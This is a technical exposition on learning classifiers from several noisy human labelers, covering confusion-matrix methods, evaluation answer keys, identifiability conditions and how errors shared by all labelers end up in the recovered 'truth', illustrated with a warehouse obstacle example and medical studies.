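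They also repeated the LabelMe test, whose labels came from 59 workers. Their method reached 85.9%, the crowd layer 81.4%, and majority voting 79.6%. Training on labels estimated by Dawid–Skene came last at 78.3%, although Rodrigues and Pereira had found it four points better than majority voting on the same data. Because the rankings depend this much on the details of training, they are weak evidence for choosing between methods a few points apart.

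### Errors that depend on the image

Using a single matrix per labeler means assuming that each labeler is equally reliable on every image of a class. Raykar and colleagues noted in a footnote that this isn't quite true of radiologists, some of whom are especially good at certain kinds of lesion. They also acknowledged that radiologists' labels are correlated, since nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer. Tanno and colleagues also identified the single matrix as a limitation, because labelers disagree mostly on difficult images.

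Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, let the confusion matrices vary with the image and the pixel. Segmentation means deciding whether each pixel belongs to, say, a tumour. One network estimates the true outline, and a second takes the same image and outputs a separate confusion matrix for each labeler at every pixel. The second network can learn, for example, that one radiologist draws borders too wide while another overlooks small lesions. For an image of 180 by 180 pixels with two classes, it outputs 129,600 numbers per labeler.

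They tested the method on brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, after distorting the existing lesion outlines to simulate five labelers. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two outlines overlap and is 100% when the outlines coincide.

| Source of the training signal | Dice, all outlines available | Dice, one outline per image |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 47.8% | – |
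| STAPLE | 55.1% | 35.7% |
| One fixed matrix per labeler | 61.6% | 40.3% |
| A matrix per pixel, no trace penalty | 65.8% | 54.8% |
| A matrix per pixel, with trace penalty | 67.6% | 56.4% |

Letting the matrices vary helps most when each image has only one outline. STAPLE does badly in that case because it fits each image separately and has no second outline to compare with the first, while the networks can learn a labeler's habits from other images. However, the comparison favours the method because the simulated labelers' habits depended on shape and position, and a matrix per pixel can describe such errors.

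More flexible matrices also make the ambiguity worse. If a labeler marks a pixel as tumour and the classifier disagrees, training can change either the classifier or that pixel's matrix. *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) points out that infinitely many combinations of classifier and matrices fit the labels equally well, so any such method needs a regulariser. It objects that the trace penalty relies on the correct label dominating the average matrix. Its own regulariser favours confident classifiers, which assumes that an image never leaves the true answer uncertain. Zhang and colleagues assume a version of the dominance condition at each pixel, which excludes any region where the labelers usually go wrong together.

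Recent work tries either to enrich the matrices or to simplify them. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025), which trains classifiers from very few labels, still uses matrices that do not depend on the image and lists image-dependent ones as a next step. *Understanding the Essence* (2025) handles people who label only a few items by describing each labeler with a small set of prototype matrices shared by all labelers, which leaves far fewer parameters to estimate.

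### Objects that labelers leave out

In object detection, a labeler has to find each object, draw a box around it and name it. *Bayesian Detector Combination for Object Detection with Crowdsourced Annotations* (Tan, Isupova and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to this task. The method matches each labeler's box to the detector's most similar proposed box. From the differences, it estimates how far each person's boxes tend to be shifted or stretched, corrects for this, and averages the boxes with more weight on consistent labelers. It models each labeler's naming errors with a confusion matrix. The combined boxes then serve as training targets, and the procedure repeats with the improved detector.

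They tested it on VinDr-CXR, a set of 15,000 chest X-rays in which 17 radiologists marked 14 kinds of abnormality, with at least three radiologists per image. They scored detectors by average precision, which combines how many abnormalities a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. With one popular detector, majority voting gave 13.9, training on every box as drawn gave 17.4, and the new method gave 19.2. With two other detectors, the gains over using every box were 0.7 and 1.1 points. These improvements are modest. Keeping every box beat majority voting with two of the three detectors, presumably because a vote discards findings that only one radiologist noticed.

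This model does not account for labelers missing an object. Its confusion matrices cover the classes assigned to boxes that someone drew and have no entry for drawing no box. The method creates a combined box only where at least one labeler drew one, and gives it less weight in the loss if few did. A faint nodule that one radiologist in three finds therefore counts for less than an obvious one, and a nodule that nobody finds produces no training target.

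Omissions are common even in the datasets that researchers use as answer keys. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) had people relabel images from four well-known benchmarks, which raised the number of objects by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. Part of the increase in COCO and KITTI comes from regions that the original labels had ignored or grouped together, so those two figures overstate how much the original labelers overlooked. Even this more careful labeling misses objects that no one can see in a picture, because the new labelers also worked from the images.

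Whether researchers detect omissions also depends on how they compare labels. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) describes a test in which 104 people outlined objects in images of murky water. The study compares their outlines with each other and with a reference, and one of its measures lowers a person's score for each reference object they missed. If two people miss the same object, only comparison with the reference can reveal the omission, and only if whoever made the reference noticed the object.

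### Results in 2026

Most of the accuracies above predate 2025, and each team chose its own baselines and settings. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (November 2026), Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues report less encouraging results. They trained classifiers on six datasets of images, text and music, each with 20 to 2,571 labelers. Their comparison included the crowd layer and two successors: CoNAL, which adds a matrix of confusions common to all labelers, and Annot-Mix, which trains on blends of images and of labelers.

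Annot-Mix had the best overall F1, which balances missed cases against false positives, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Calibration matters to a team that sets its own threshold for stopping a robot. No method was significantly better than training on majority votes in both F1 and calibration. Wullschleger and colleagues did not tune each method's settings, which can change such results considerably, so it is unclear whether tuning would remove the trade-off.

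The room for improvement also differs greatly between datasets. In CIFAR-10H, each image has about 51 labels and the majority is right 99.2% of the time, which leaves almost nothing to correct. In dopanim, 20 laypeople labeled animals that look alike, with about five labels per image. Individuals were right 66% of the time and the majority 81%. Knowing who confuses which species helps on this dataset. Dawid–Skene and other methods with confusion matrices recovered the true labels clearly better than methods that treat all wrong answers alike.

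### How the answer keys were made

All these scores depend on an answer key, and the keys differ in what they can reveal.

| Experiment | Whose labels the method learned from | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Tanno and colleagues | 4 simulated labelers | the dataset's original labels |
| Brain lesions, Zhang and colleagues | 5 simulated labelers | the outlines before distortion |
| Heart ultrasound, Tanno and colleagues | 6 sonographers, 2 non-experts | agreement among the 3 most experienced sonographers |
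| Lung lesions, Zhang and colleagues | 4 radiologists | a STAPLE-type combination of the 4 radiologists' outlines |
| Chest X-rays, Tan and colleagues | 17 radiologists | consensus of 5 expert radiologists |
| Breast lesions, Raykar and colleagues | 4 radiologists | biopsy |

With synthetic errors, researchers know exactly which labels they changed. In medical scans, however, the undistorted outline is usually an expert's drawing too, so any mistake in it is treated as truth. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026), a critical study of methods for merging medical outlines, uses computer-drawn ellipses instead of scans, on the grounds that a rigorous test requires an exact truth. But synthetic errors follow the pattern researchers program. If a program draws each labeler's mistakes separately, a high score shows only that the method can undo individual errors.

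The heart ultrasound test used real labels on 240,000 training images, each showing the heart from one of six angles. Tanno and colleagues scored classifiers on images where the three most experienced sonographers agreed, treating the agreed label as correct. This is sensible when nothing better is available, but it removes images that experts find difficult and keeps images that all three misread in the same way, on which a classifier's correct answer is marked wrong.

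The lung experiment is more circular. Four radiologists had outlined lesions on CT scans, and Zhang and colleagues used a variant of STAPLE to combine the outlines into a "gold standard" for the test images. The score therefore measures how well a network trained on these radiologists' labels predicts the output of a label model applied to their labels for other patients. The researchers also cropped the scans around places where at least one radiologist had marked a lesion. A lesion that all four missed could appear in the test images only if it happened to lie near a place one of them had marked.

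Some studies define errors relative to the consensus. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates dermatologists with a confusion matrix that gives the probability of each diagnosis given the majority diagnosis. For three easily confused skin conditions, the simulated dermatologists match the majority only 62 to 67% of the time. A mistake that the majority shares counts as correct, as in the trial by Chew and colleagues.

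Expert consensus is still a useful standard for testing detectors. The five radiologists who labeled the chest X-ray test images probably made fewer mistakes than the 17 who labeled the training images, and they could resolve their disagreements. A detector that agrees with them more often has come closer to a better-informed belief. But they also relied on X-rays, so agreement with them cannot show whether the detector finds abnormalities that experts can't see on an X-ray.

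In the warehouse example, such a key can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a panel of experts labels the 1,000 test frames using the same camera images as the labelers, but makes no careless errors. Their key has an obstacle on 160 frames and empty floor on 840. A model that reports exactly the 160 visible obstacles scores 100%. A model that also uses the second sensor and correctly reports all 200 obstacles scores 96%, because 40 of its correct reports count as false alarms.

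Four radiologists rated each of 75 breast lesions on a five-point scale, and Raykar and colleagues compared the combined ratings with biopsies. Majority voting classified 8 of the 28 malignant lesions as "benign" or "probably benign". The EM method reduced this to 4, all classified as "benign". These counts are rough because the sample is small, but they show the value of an independent measurement, since scoring the model against its own consensus would have counted those four errors as correct.

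## When labels alone determine the hidden variable

Without an independent measurement such as a biopsy, a label model has to estimate both the class frequencies and the labelers' error rates from the labels alone. Several combinations of frequencies and error rates might fit the labels equally well, in which case no algorithm could determine from the labels which combination is correct.

A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters could have produced the observed distribution of labels. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) ask whether you could, in principle, recover the parameters if you knew the exact probability of every pattern of labels. If you could, any remaining uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more labels will reduce it. Otherwise, the same explanations remain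 possible however many labels you collect.

Identifiability concerns the class frequencies and error rates, not the answer for each item. Even when the three warehouse labelers' error rates were known exactly, 46 errors remained in 1,000 frames. Except where noted, all the results below assume conditional independence.

### Recovering the rates from three labelers

An "obstacle" label counts as 1 and an "empty" label as 0. Let *Z* be 1 for a frame with an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the proportion of frames with an obstacle. Let *a*ⱼ be labeler *j*'s false-alarm rate, and *d*ⱼ their detection rate minus *a*ⱼ. A perfect labeler has *d* = 1, and one who ignores the frame has *d* = 0. Labeler *j*'s average label over frames with a given *Z* is *a*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ*Z*.

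Under conditional independence, two labelers' answers vary together only because both depend on *Z*. Their covariance, which is the average product of their labels minus the product of their averages, is therefore

Cov(*i*, *j*) = *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ Var(*Z*) = *p*(1 − *p*) *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ.

In the warehouse, *p* is 0.2, and the best, middle and weakest labelers have *d* = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, the covariances are 0.0864 for the best and middle labelers, 0.0288 for the best and weakest, and 0.0192 for the middle and weakest.

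You can get the same numbers by counting labels. Out of 1,000 frames, the best labeler says "obstacle" on 230 and the middle one on 320. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "obstacle" on about 74 frames, but they both say it on 160, an excess of 86. The middle and weakest labelers also both say "obstacle" on 160 frames, but the weakest says it so often that you would expect 141 by chance, so the excess is only 19.

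Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third gives *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁² = 0.1296, where labeler 1 is the best one. This doesn't yet separate *p* from *d*₁. If obstacles were in 25% of frames and the labelers had *d* = 0.83, 0.55 and 0.18, the averages and covariances would be the same. The third moment settles the matter. For each frame, subtract each labeler's average from their label and multiply the three results. The average of this product is

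*T* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃,

which is 0.0104 in the warehouse but would be 0.0080 with obstacles in 25% of frames. To solve for *p*, square *T* and divide by the product of the three covariances. The *d*'s cancel, leaving

(1 − 2*p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = 2.25.

Since (1 − 2*p*)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6.25 = 0.16, so *p* is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the labelers are better than chance, a positive *T* means that *p* is below one half, so *p* = 0.2. Then *d*₁² = 0.1296/0.16 = 0.81, so *d*₁ = 0.9. The best labeler's average label is 0.23, so their false-alarm rate is 0.23 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.05 and their detection rate is 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. The same steps recover the other two labelers' rates.

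The calculation fails if one of the three ignores the frames, because two covariances and the third moment are then zero. Allman and colleagues call a model generically identifiable when such exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the possible parameter values. They point out that biologists had long used such models to classify bacteria, even though the models are not strictly identifiable.

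If a labeler is nearly but not completely useless, the formula for *d*₁² still works but needs more data. It divides by the covariance between the middle and weakest labelers, whose true value is 0.0192. With 1,000 frames, the estimate of that covariance has a standard error of about 0.007, more than a third of the true value. With 100,000 frames, the standard error falls to 0.0007.

### Why two labelers are not enough

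Two labelers provide three observable quantities, their two averages and one covariance, but there are five unknowns. On 16% of frames, the best and middle warehouse labelers both say "obstacle". Only the best says it on 7%, only the middle on 16%, and neither on 61%. All three explanations below predict exactly these figures.

| Explanation | Frames with an obstacle | Best labeler: detections, false alarms | Middle labeler: detections, false alarms |
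|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rates | 20% | 95%, 5% | 80%, 20% |
| The best labeler never errs | 23% | 100%, 0% | 70%, 21% |
| The middle labeler never errs | 32% | 50%, 10% | 100%, 0% |

Adding a third labeler makes it possible to choose between the explanations. If the best labeler never erred, as the second explanation assumes, then among the frames they call "obstacle", the middle labeler's answer would not help predict the weakest labeler's. But the weakest labeler says "obstacle" on 59% of the frames where the middle labeler agrees with the best and on 51% of those where the middle labeler disagrees, so the second explanation is wrong. A similar comparison rules out the third.

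Many training sets have only one label per item. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) concludes that one label per item can't determine the error rates without further assumptions, and that *C* classes require at least 2*C* − 1 labels per item. For two classes, the minimum is three labels, as in the warehouse.

### Which class is which

The equations also have a solution with *p* = 0.8, where obstacles are in 80% of frames and every *d* is negative. The best labeler then says "obstacle" on only 5% of the frames that have one and on 95% of those that don't. This solution swaps the names of the two classes, which also leaves the Dawid–Skene likelihood unchanged. With *K* classes there are *K*! ways to name them, or about 3.6 million for ten classes.

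The usual remedy is to assume that most labelers beat chance, meaning that their *d* is positive. The covariance of two labelers is positive if both beat chance or both do worse than chance, and negative if only one beats chance, so it would be enough to know that one particular labeler beats chance. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, suggest assuming this about one labeler when the labelers are language models. Assuming it of most labelers avoids having to vouch for any particular one. With more classes, each recovered class also needs a name. A common choice, described in the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, is to assume that correct labels dominate every labeler's confusion matrix.

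These assumptions are usually reasonable, but the labels can't confirm them. They also concern a labeler's overall record on a class, so a labeler can satisfy them and still fail on one kind of obstacle.

### Three labelers and many classes

With *K* classes, the probabilities of all the label patterns from three labelers form a *K* × *K* × *K* table, or tensor. Under conditional independence, this table is the sum of *K* simpler tables, one per class. In the table for class *k*, the cell for labels *a*, *b* and *c* contains πₖ θ₁(*k*, *a*) θ₂(*k*, *b*) θ₃(*k*, *c*), where πₖ is the class frequency and θⱼ is labeler *j*'s confusion matrix. Recovering the rates means splitting the full table into these simpler tables, which is called tensor decomposition.

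In 1977 Kruskal proved that only one such split exists, apart from the order of the pieces, if

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ ≥ 2*K* + 2.

Here *k*ⱼ is the Kruskal rank of labeler *j*'s confusion matrix, the largest number *r* such that, in any set of *r* rows, no row is a weighted combination of the others. Each row describes how the labeler responds to one class, so a high rank means the labeler responds to the classes in truly different ways.

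With two classes, a labeler whose two rows differ has rank 2, so three such labelers have ranks that sum to 6, exactly the minimum the condition requires. A labeler who ignores the items has identical rows and rank 1, which lowers the sum to 5. The same exception stopped the calculation with covariances. With more classes, three labelers of full rank *K* reach 3*K*, which is more than the condition requires. For four classes, Egami and Shin note that ranks of 4, 4 and 2 are enough, so the third labeler need not distinguish all four.

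Labelers who can only answer yes or no have a rank of at most 2, so the ranks of three such labelers sum to at most 6, below the 8 required for three classes. Allman and colleagues get around this by merging labelers. Two yes-or-no labelers have four possible joint answers, so the pair can be treated as one labeler with four labels. Two such pairs and a fifth labeler can reach ranks of 4, 4 and 2, which is enough for four classes at almost all error rates.

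Merging labelers into groups also allows some dependence between them. Egami and Shin suggest putting two language models from the same family in one group, where their errors can be correlated as long as at least three groups err independently of one another.

Under Kruskal's condition, three labels per item can be enough for ten classes, although 2*C* − 1 is 19. Three suffice if no row of any confusion matrix is a weighted combination of the other rows. Otherwise, the larger number may be necessary. Both results assume that the number of classes is known. If labelers treat two kinds of obstacle differently, the data have three classes, and a model with only "obstacle" and "no obstacle" may fit them badly.

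### Working with pairs instead of triples

To estimate a three-way table, you need many items that the same three people have labeled. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) uses only tables of how often two labelers gave each pair of labels. Estimating these tables to the same accuracy takes fewer shared items, and the advantage grows with the number of classes.

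Pairs of labelers were not enough in the warehouse, so the method also needs class specialists. The middle labeler detects 80% of obstacles but agrees with only 70% of the best labeler's "obstacle" labels, because about 17% of those labels are false alarms. If the best labeler never raised a false alarm, every frame with that label would contain an obstacle, and the middle labeler would agree with exactly 80% of them.

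The same reasoning works with many classes. A labeler's answers on the items that a colleague calls "truck" follow an average of the rows of that labeler's confusion matrix, weighted by the true classes of those items. If the colleague is a truck specialist, who never labels anything else "truck", the average reduces to the truck row. With a specialist for every class, you can recover every row.

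The algorithm works without anyone identifying the specialists beforehand. An average lies between the things it averages, so the pure rows are the most extreme answer patterns in the data, and the algorithm searches for these extremes. Specialists may make occasional mistakes. One well-trained labeler can serve as the specialist for every class, provided that this person labels enough of the same items as each of the other labelers.

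A second, slower algorithm in the same paper works with less expert labelers, but its guarantee requires two separate groups of labelers, each with specialists or near-specialists for every class. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call this requirement restrictive and show that one set of specialists is enough. Their method needs a table comparing each labeler with an independent copy of themselves. This table cannot be observed, so they reconstruct it from the labeler's overlaps with other labelers.

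Tests in the 2019 paper show that the amount of data matters a lot even when a model is identifiable. The labelers were classifiers trained on Nursery, a dataset with four classes. When every classifier labeled every item, the slower pairwise algorithm had an error rate of 2.7%, Dawid–Skene, started from majority votes, had 2.9%, and the two tensor methods had 3.1% and 18.0%. When each classifier labeled only a random fifth of the items, the error rate was 13.1% for the pairwise algorithm, 19.8% and 44.3% for the tensor methods, and 19.8% for majority voting. Dawid–Skene's rose to 66.6% because starting from majority votes now led it to a poor solution.

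The differences were much smaller for 800 sentence pairs labeled by online workers. The pairwise algorithm had an error rate of 7.1% and Dawid–Skene 7.3%, compared with 10.3% for majority voting. A guarantee of identifiability is therefore most valuable when labels are sparse, and ordinary EM can be very accurate without one.

### Can the labels test the independence assumption?

Three labelers giving yes-or-no answers can produce eight patterns of answers. The proportions of these patterns add up to 1, so seven are free to vary. The model also has seven unknowns: the class frequency and two rates for each labeler. Because the numbers match, the model can usually fit the observed proportions exactly, whether or not the labelers err independently. The fit therefore reveals only gross failures of the model, such as a negative product of the three pairwise covariances, which the model rules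 out, or an estimated rate above 100%.

More labelers make a test possible. For *J* labelers there are 2ᴶ − 1 free proportions and 2*J* + 1 unknowns, which leaves

2ᴶ − 2*J* − 2

restrictions that the data could violate. That makes none for three labelers, 6 for four, 20 for five and 1,002 for ten.

With four labelers, some of the restrictions are easy to see. Each covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times two of the *d*'s, so

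Cov(1, 2) Cov(3, 4) = Cov(1, 3) Cov(2, 4) = Cov(1, 4) Cov(2, 3).

With a fourth warehouse labeler at *d* = 0.5, each product is about 0.00138. If the fourth labeler sometimes copied the best one, their covariance would rise and the last product would no longer match the others.

Egami and Shin recommend comparing the observed frequency of every label pattern with the frequency the fitted model predicts. They also recommend repeating the analysis with different sets of three or more labelers, which should give the same result apart from sampling error. A mismatch is evidence against the model, but a match doesn't establish independence, because a small sample can hide moderate dependence and some kinds of shared error satisfy every restriction.

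Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of free proportions is also an unreliable test. Allman and colleagues discuss an example by Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no labelers, which has 14 unknowns and 15 free proportions. The distributions that the model can produce vary in only 13 independent directions, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same label proportions. A fifth labeler would solve the problem for almost all error rates. The labelers can then be grouped into two pairs and a single labeler, whose ranks can reach 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the required 8.

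When there are too few labelers to test whether their errors are independent, the remaining check is to compare results with an answer key. Egami and Shin provide one case where independence holds and one where it may not. For the first, they simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements and made the errors independent. Using three simulated labelers, they estimated how the advertisements' tone differed between Facebook and television. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the right value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for intervals based on majority votes.

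They then used real labels from three language models, which judged whether 1,412 online complaints in China accused local officials of wrongdoing. The goal was to estimate a regression coefficient linking such accusations to whether officials reported the complaint upward. Expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.04. The three-labeler method gave −0.84 without using those labels, while the individual models gave values between −1.87 and −0.39. In repeated resampling, the method's 95% intervals contained the experts' value 86% of the time. The shortfall may be due to mistakes the models shared, or to the sample being much smaller than in the simulation. The method still came much closer to the experts' value than any single model did, although nobody had verified its main assumption.

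### Adding the images

End-to-end methods estimate *f*(*x*), the probability of an obstacle in image *x*, instead of a single frequency *p*. If labeler *j*'s confusion matrix is the same for every image, the predicted probability that they label *x* "obstacle" is *a*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ*f*(*x*).

As with the identity matrix in the warehouse, squeezing the classifier's outputs toward the middle while making every labeler look more accurate can leave these chances unchanged. So can stretching the outputs apart and making the labelers look less accurate. In *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels*, Ibrahim and colleagues write this in general form as

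*A*ⱼ*f*(*x*) = (*A*ⱼ*Q*)(*Q*⁻¹*f*(*x*)),

where *A*ⱼ is labeler *j*'s confusion matrix with the classes as columns, *f*(*x*) is now the list of class probabilities, and *Q* is any invertible matrix that leaves valid probabilities on both sides.

Stretching is impossible if some images certainly contain an obstacle and others certainly don't, because the correct outputs for those images are already 1 and 0. Squeezing is impossible if the labelers include two specialists, one who never raises a false alarm and one who never misses an obstacle, because making them look more accurate would require rates below 0% or above 100%. When both conditions hold, only the correct solution remains. Without specialists, squeezing is still possible, but the regulariser that rewards spread-out outputs can select the correct solution if the images are varied enough.

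Ibrahim and colleagues prove that this still works approximately with a finite number of labels, near-specialists, and nearly clear-cut images. Their proof does not assume that the labelers err independently of one another, which surprised them because researchers often derive the method from that assumption. The training loss compares each labeler's answers only with the prediction for that labeler, so it does not depend on which mistakes coincide. The proof does assume that error rates stay the same across images of the same class.

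The argument fails if the matrix can vary freely with the image. If each labeler has a 5% probability of calling a frame "obstacle", it could be that *f*(*x*) = 0 and the frame's false-alarm rate is 5%, or that *f*(*x*) = 1 and its detection rate is 5%. Both explanations fit perfectly, as do all those between them. Clear-cut examples elsewhere don't help, since every image can have its own matrix. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* describes identification as substantially harder in this setting and says the field lacks a unified account of when it is possible.

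Collecting several labels per image may not be enough if error rates depend on the image. Egami and Shin let error rates vary with features of an item, such as the length or difficulty of a text, and apply the three-labeler argument separately at each value of those features, which requires both classes to be possible at each value. If the features include the whole image, and the image determines whether there is an obstacle, then *f*(*x*) is 0 or 1. The factor *f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*)), which replaces *p*(1 − *p*), is then zero, and so are all the covariances. The features therefore have to be detailed enough to explain why labelers' mistakes are correlated, but coarse enough that both classes remain possible.

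Guo, Wang and Yi (2023), in *Label Correction of Crowdsourced Noisy Annotations with an Instance-Dependent Noise Transition Model*, note that researchers have explored matrices that vary from image to image much less than fixed ones. Some methods make varying matrices manageable by limiting how they can vary. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one that first selects images whose class appears certain. On such an image, the labels directly reveal one part of each labeler's matrix. A network learns how the matrices change across images, with one component for the labeler and one for the class, and then predicts the matrices for the remaining images. This works only if the selected images belong to their assumed classes and the pattern learned from them also holds for harder images.

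*Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* (Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, 2024) gives each labeler one fixed matrix plus a correction for individual images, and assumes that the correction is zero for most images. Under suitable conditions, two or more labelers are then enough to identify *f*(*x*), because a loss that tolerates outliers can set aside the exceptional images. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, the resulting classifier had the highest average accuracy on three image datasets labeled by people. It scored 93.7% on ImageNet-15N, where the next best method scored 81.1%. On LabelMe, the scores were 87.6% and 87.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

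These gains suggest that allowing for a few exceptional images is useful in practice. But the method can detect an exception only when its labels differ from what the fixed matrices predict. If every labeler makes the same mistake on an image, the labels may look exactly like ordinary labels for another class, and the method then cannot identify the image as an exception.

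## Why a shared blind spot is absorbed into the recovered "truth"

The identifiability theorems apply to whichever hidden class makes the labelers' errors independent, even if that class is not the true state. In the warehouse, that class is whether a frame looks as if it has an obstacle, so a label model recovers what the labelers believe.

### The argument from appearance

The argument has three premises:

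1. The labels depend on the true state only through how the scene looks to the labelers.
2. Given how the scene looks, the labelers err independently.
3. Every scene looks one of two ways, and at least three labelers respond differently to the two.

Write *A* for the appearance of a frame, either "obstacle" or "empty floor". From the first two premises, the probability of any pattern of labels is

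P(labels) = Σₐ P(*A* = *a*) Πⱼ P(labeler *j*'s label | *A* = *a*).

This is the Dawid–Skene formula with appearance as the latent class, and it has no term for the true state. The third premise ensures that Kruskal's condition holds, so no other two-class model with independent errors gives the same probabilities. As the amount of data grows, the estimates approach the frequency of each appearance and the labelers' response rates for it.

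The failure comes mostly from the premise that labels depend on the true state only through appearance. Suppose a second warehouse has bare floor in the 40 frames where the first has hidden sheeting, and the pictures look the same to people. The labels then have the same distribution in both warehouses, so any method that uses only the labels must give both the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. This is true even if the labelers copy each other or find some pictures harder than others. The other two premises are needed only to work out which class the model recovers.

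The premise that labels depend on the truth only through appearance holds if the labelers see only the camera picture. Labeling projects often work this way, but a labeler might remember where the staff left the sheeting, or might have seen an earlier frame in which it was easier to make out.

The assumption that labels are independent given appearance is less secure, because glare or ambiguous instructions can mislead several people at once. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, point out a similar problem with medical tests: those that detect severe cases more easily than mild ones will tend to miss the same patients. If some frames are doubtful for everyone, a two-class model fits imperfectly and its latent class becomes a blend of several appearances, which still contains no information about the hidden sheeting.

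The two-way split into "obstacle" and "empty floor" is a simplification. Suppose the sheeting has a faint crease, so labelers say "obstacle" on 8% of those frames rather than 5%. The labels then carry very weak evidence of the truth. Distinguishing 8% from 5% on a single frame, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes roughly 700 labels.

### What Dawid–Skene returns for the warehouse

Suppose that five labelers each label all 1,000 frames and that every pattern of labels occurs as often as expected.

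| | Dawid–Skene estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with an obstacle | 16% | 20% |
| Each labeler's detection rate | 95% | 77% |
| Each labeler's false-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |

The true detection rate is 77% because a labeler marks 152 of the 160 visible obstacles and, by accident, 2 of the 40 hidden ones.

The covariances show how the missing obstacles make the estimated error rates too low. Across all frames, any two labelers' answers have a covariance of 0.16 × 0.84 × 0.9² = 0.109. If their answers varied together only because of the true state, the covariance would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.72² = 0.083. The other 0.026 arises because the labelers miss the same obstacles. Within the 200 frames that contain an obstacle, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9², or about 0.13. Two labelers both miss the obstacle in 18% of these frames, compared with 5% if their misses were independent. Dawid–Skene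 has no parameter for correlated mistakes, so it attributes the whole 0.109 to accuracy.

The wrong answer fits the labels much better than the right one, so a better search algorithm wouldn't help. The table compares the actual labels with those predicted from two sets of rates, assuming independent errors.

| "Obstacle" labels out of five | Actual frames | Predicted from the estimated rates | Predicted from the true rates |
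|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 650 | 619 |
| 1 | 171 | 171 | 165 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 49 |
| 4 | 33 | 33 | 81 |
| 5 | 124 | 124 | 54 |

Labelers who independently missed 23% of obstacles would often split three to two. These labelers hardly ever do, because nearly all of them see the obstacle or nearly all of them miss it. The labels are about 10³⁹ times more probable under the estimated rates than under the true rates, so maximum likelihood selects the shared belief. This factor grows with every additional frame.

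Tests of independence don't catch the mistake either. The wrong solution satisfies all 20 restrictions on five labelers' answers, because the labelers' errors are independent given a frame's appearance. The true state would fail the test, because errors are correlated among the frames with an obstacle. Passing shows that some two-way division of the frames accounts for all the agreement between labelers, but not which division it is.

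### More labelers, more false confidence

The model starts with odds of 0.16 to 0.84 that a frame contains an obstacle, and each "empty" label divides those odds by 19. If all five labelers call the frame empty, the model puts the probability of an obstacle at about 8 in 100 million. In reality, 31 of the 650 frames that all five call empty contain an obstacle, which is 4.8%.

| Labelers, all saying "empty" | Probability of an obstacle, by the estimated rates | Actual frequency |
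|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 28 in a million | 4.8% |
| 5 | 8 in 100 million | 4.8% |
| 10 | 3 in 100 trillion | 4.8% |

The first few labels help because they remove frames with a visible obstacle that one labeler overlooked. After that, more labels don't change the actual frequency and only make the model more confident. Its output is correct as the probability that the frame looks like an obstacle to a person, but wrong if read as the probability of hitting something.

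A perception model trained with a confusion matrix for each labeler makes the same error. Labelers mark hidden obstacles 5% of the time, which is the rate the matrices predict for empty floor, so the loss is smallest when the classifier gives these frames an obstacle probability of 0. Ordinary training would give them 0.05. Correcting for the labelers' mistakes therefore moves the output further from the truth, even though the classifier has the second sensor's readings. It will report the 160 visible obstacles with more confidence but miss the 40 hidden ones.

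### Two cases where the answers were known

In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) fitted the independence model to the results of three hearing tests on 666 subjects. They also had a gold-standard measure of hearing impairment, which the model did not use.

| | Model | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1: detections, false alarms | 84%, 13% | 66%, 40% |
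| Test 2: detections, false alarms | 76%, 13% | 63%, 36% |
| Test 3: detections, false alarms | 90%, 31% | 75%, 54% |
| Impaired, if all three tests are negative | 0.9% | 23% |
| Impaired, if all three tests are positive | 99% | 63% |

The pattern is the same as in the warehouse, except that here the model overstates how common the condition is. The tests shared false alarms as well as misses. Of the 207 subjects who tested positive on all three, more than a third had normal hearing. Comparison with the gold standard showed that the tests' errors were far from independent. The test results alone couldn't have revealed this, because there were only three tests.

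The hearing tests are instruments, so their shared errors come from responding to something other than hearing loss, not from a belief. The later journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. That is too harsh for the warehouse, where the estimates accurately describe what the labelers believe instead of what is true.

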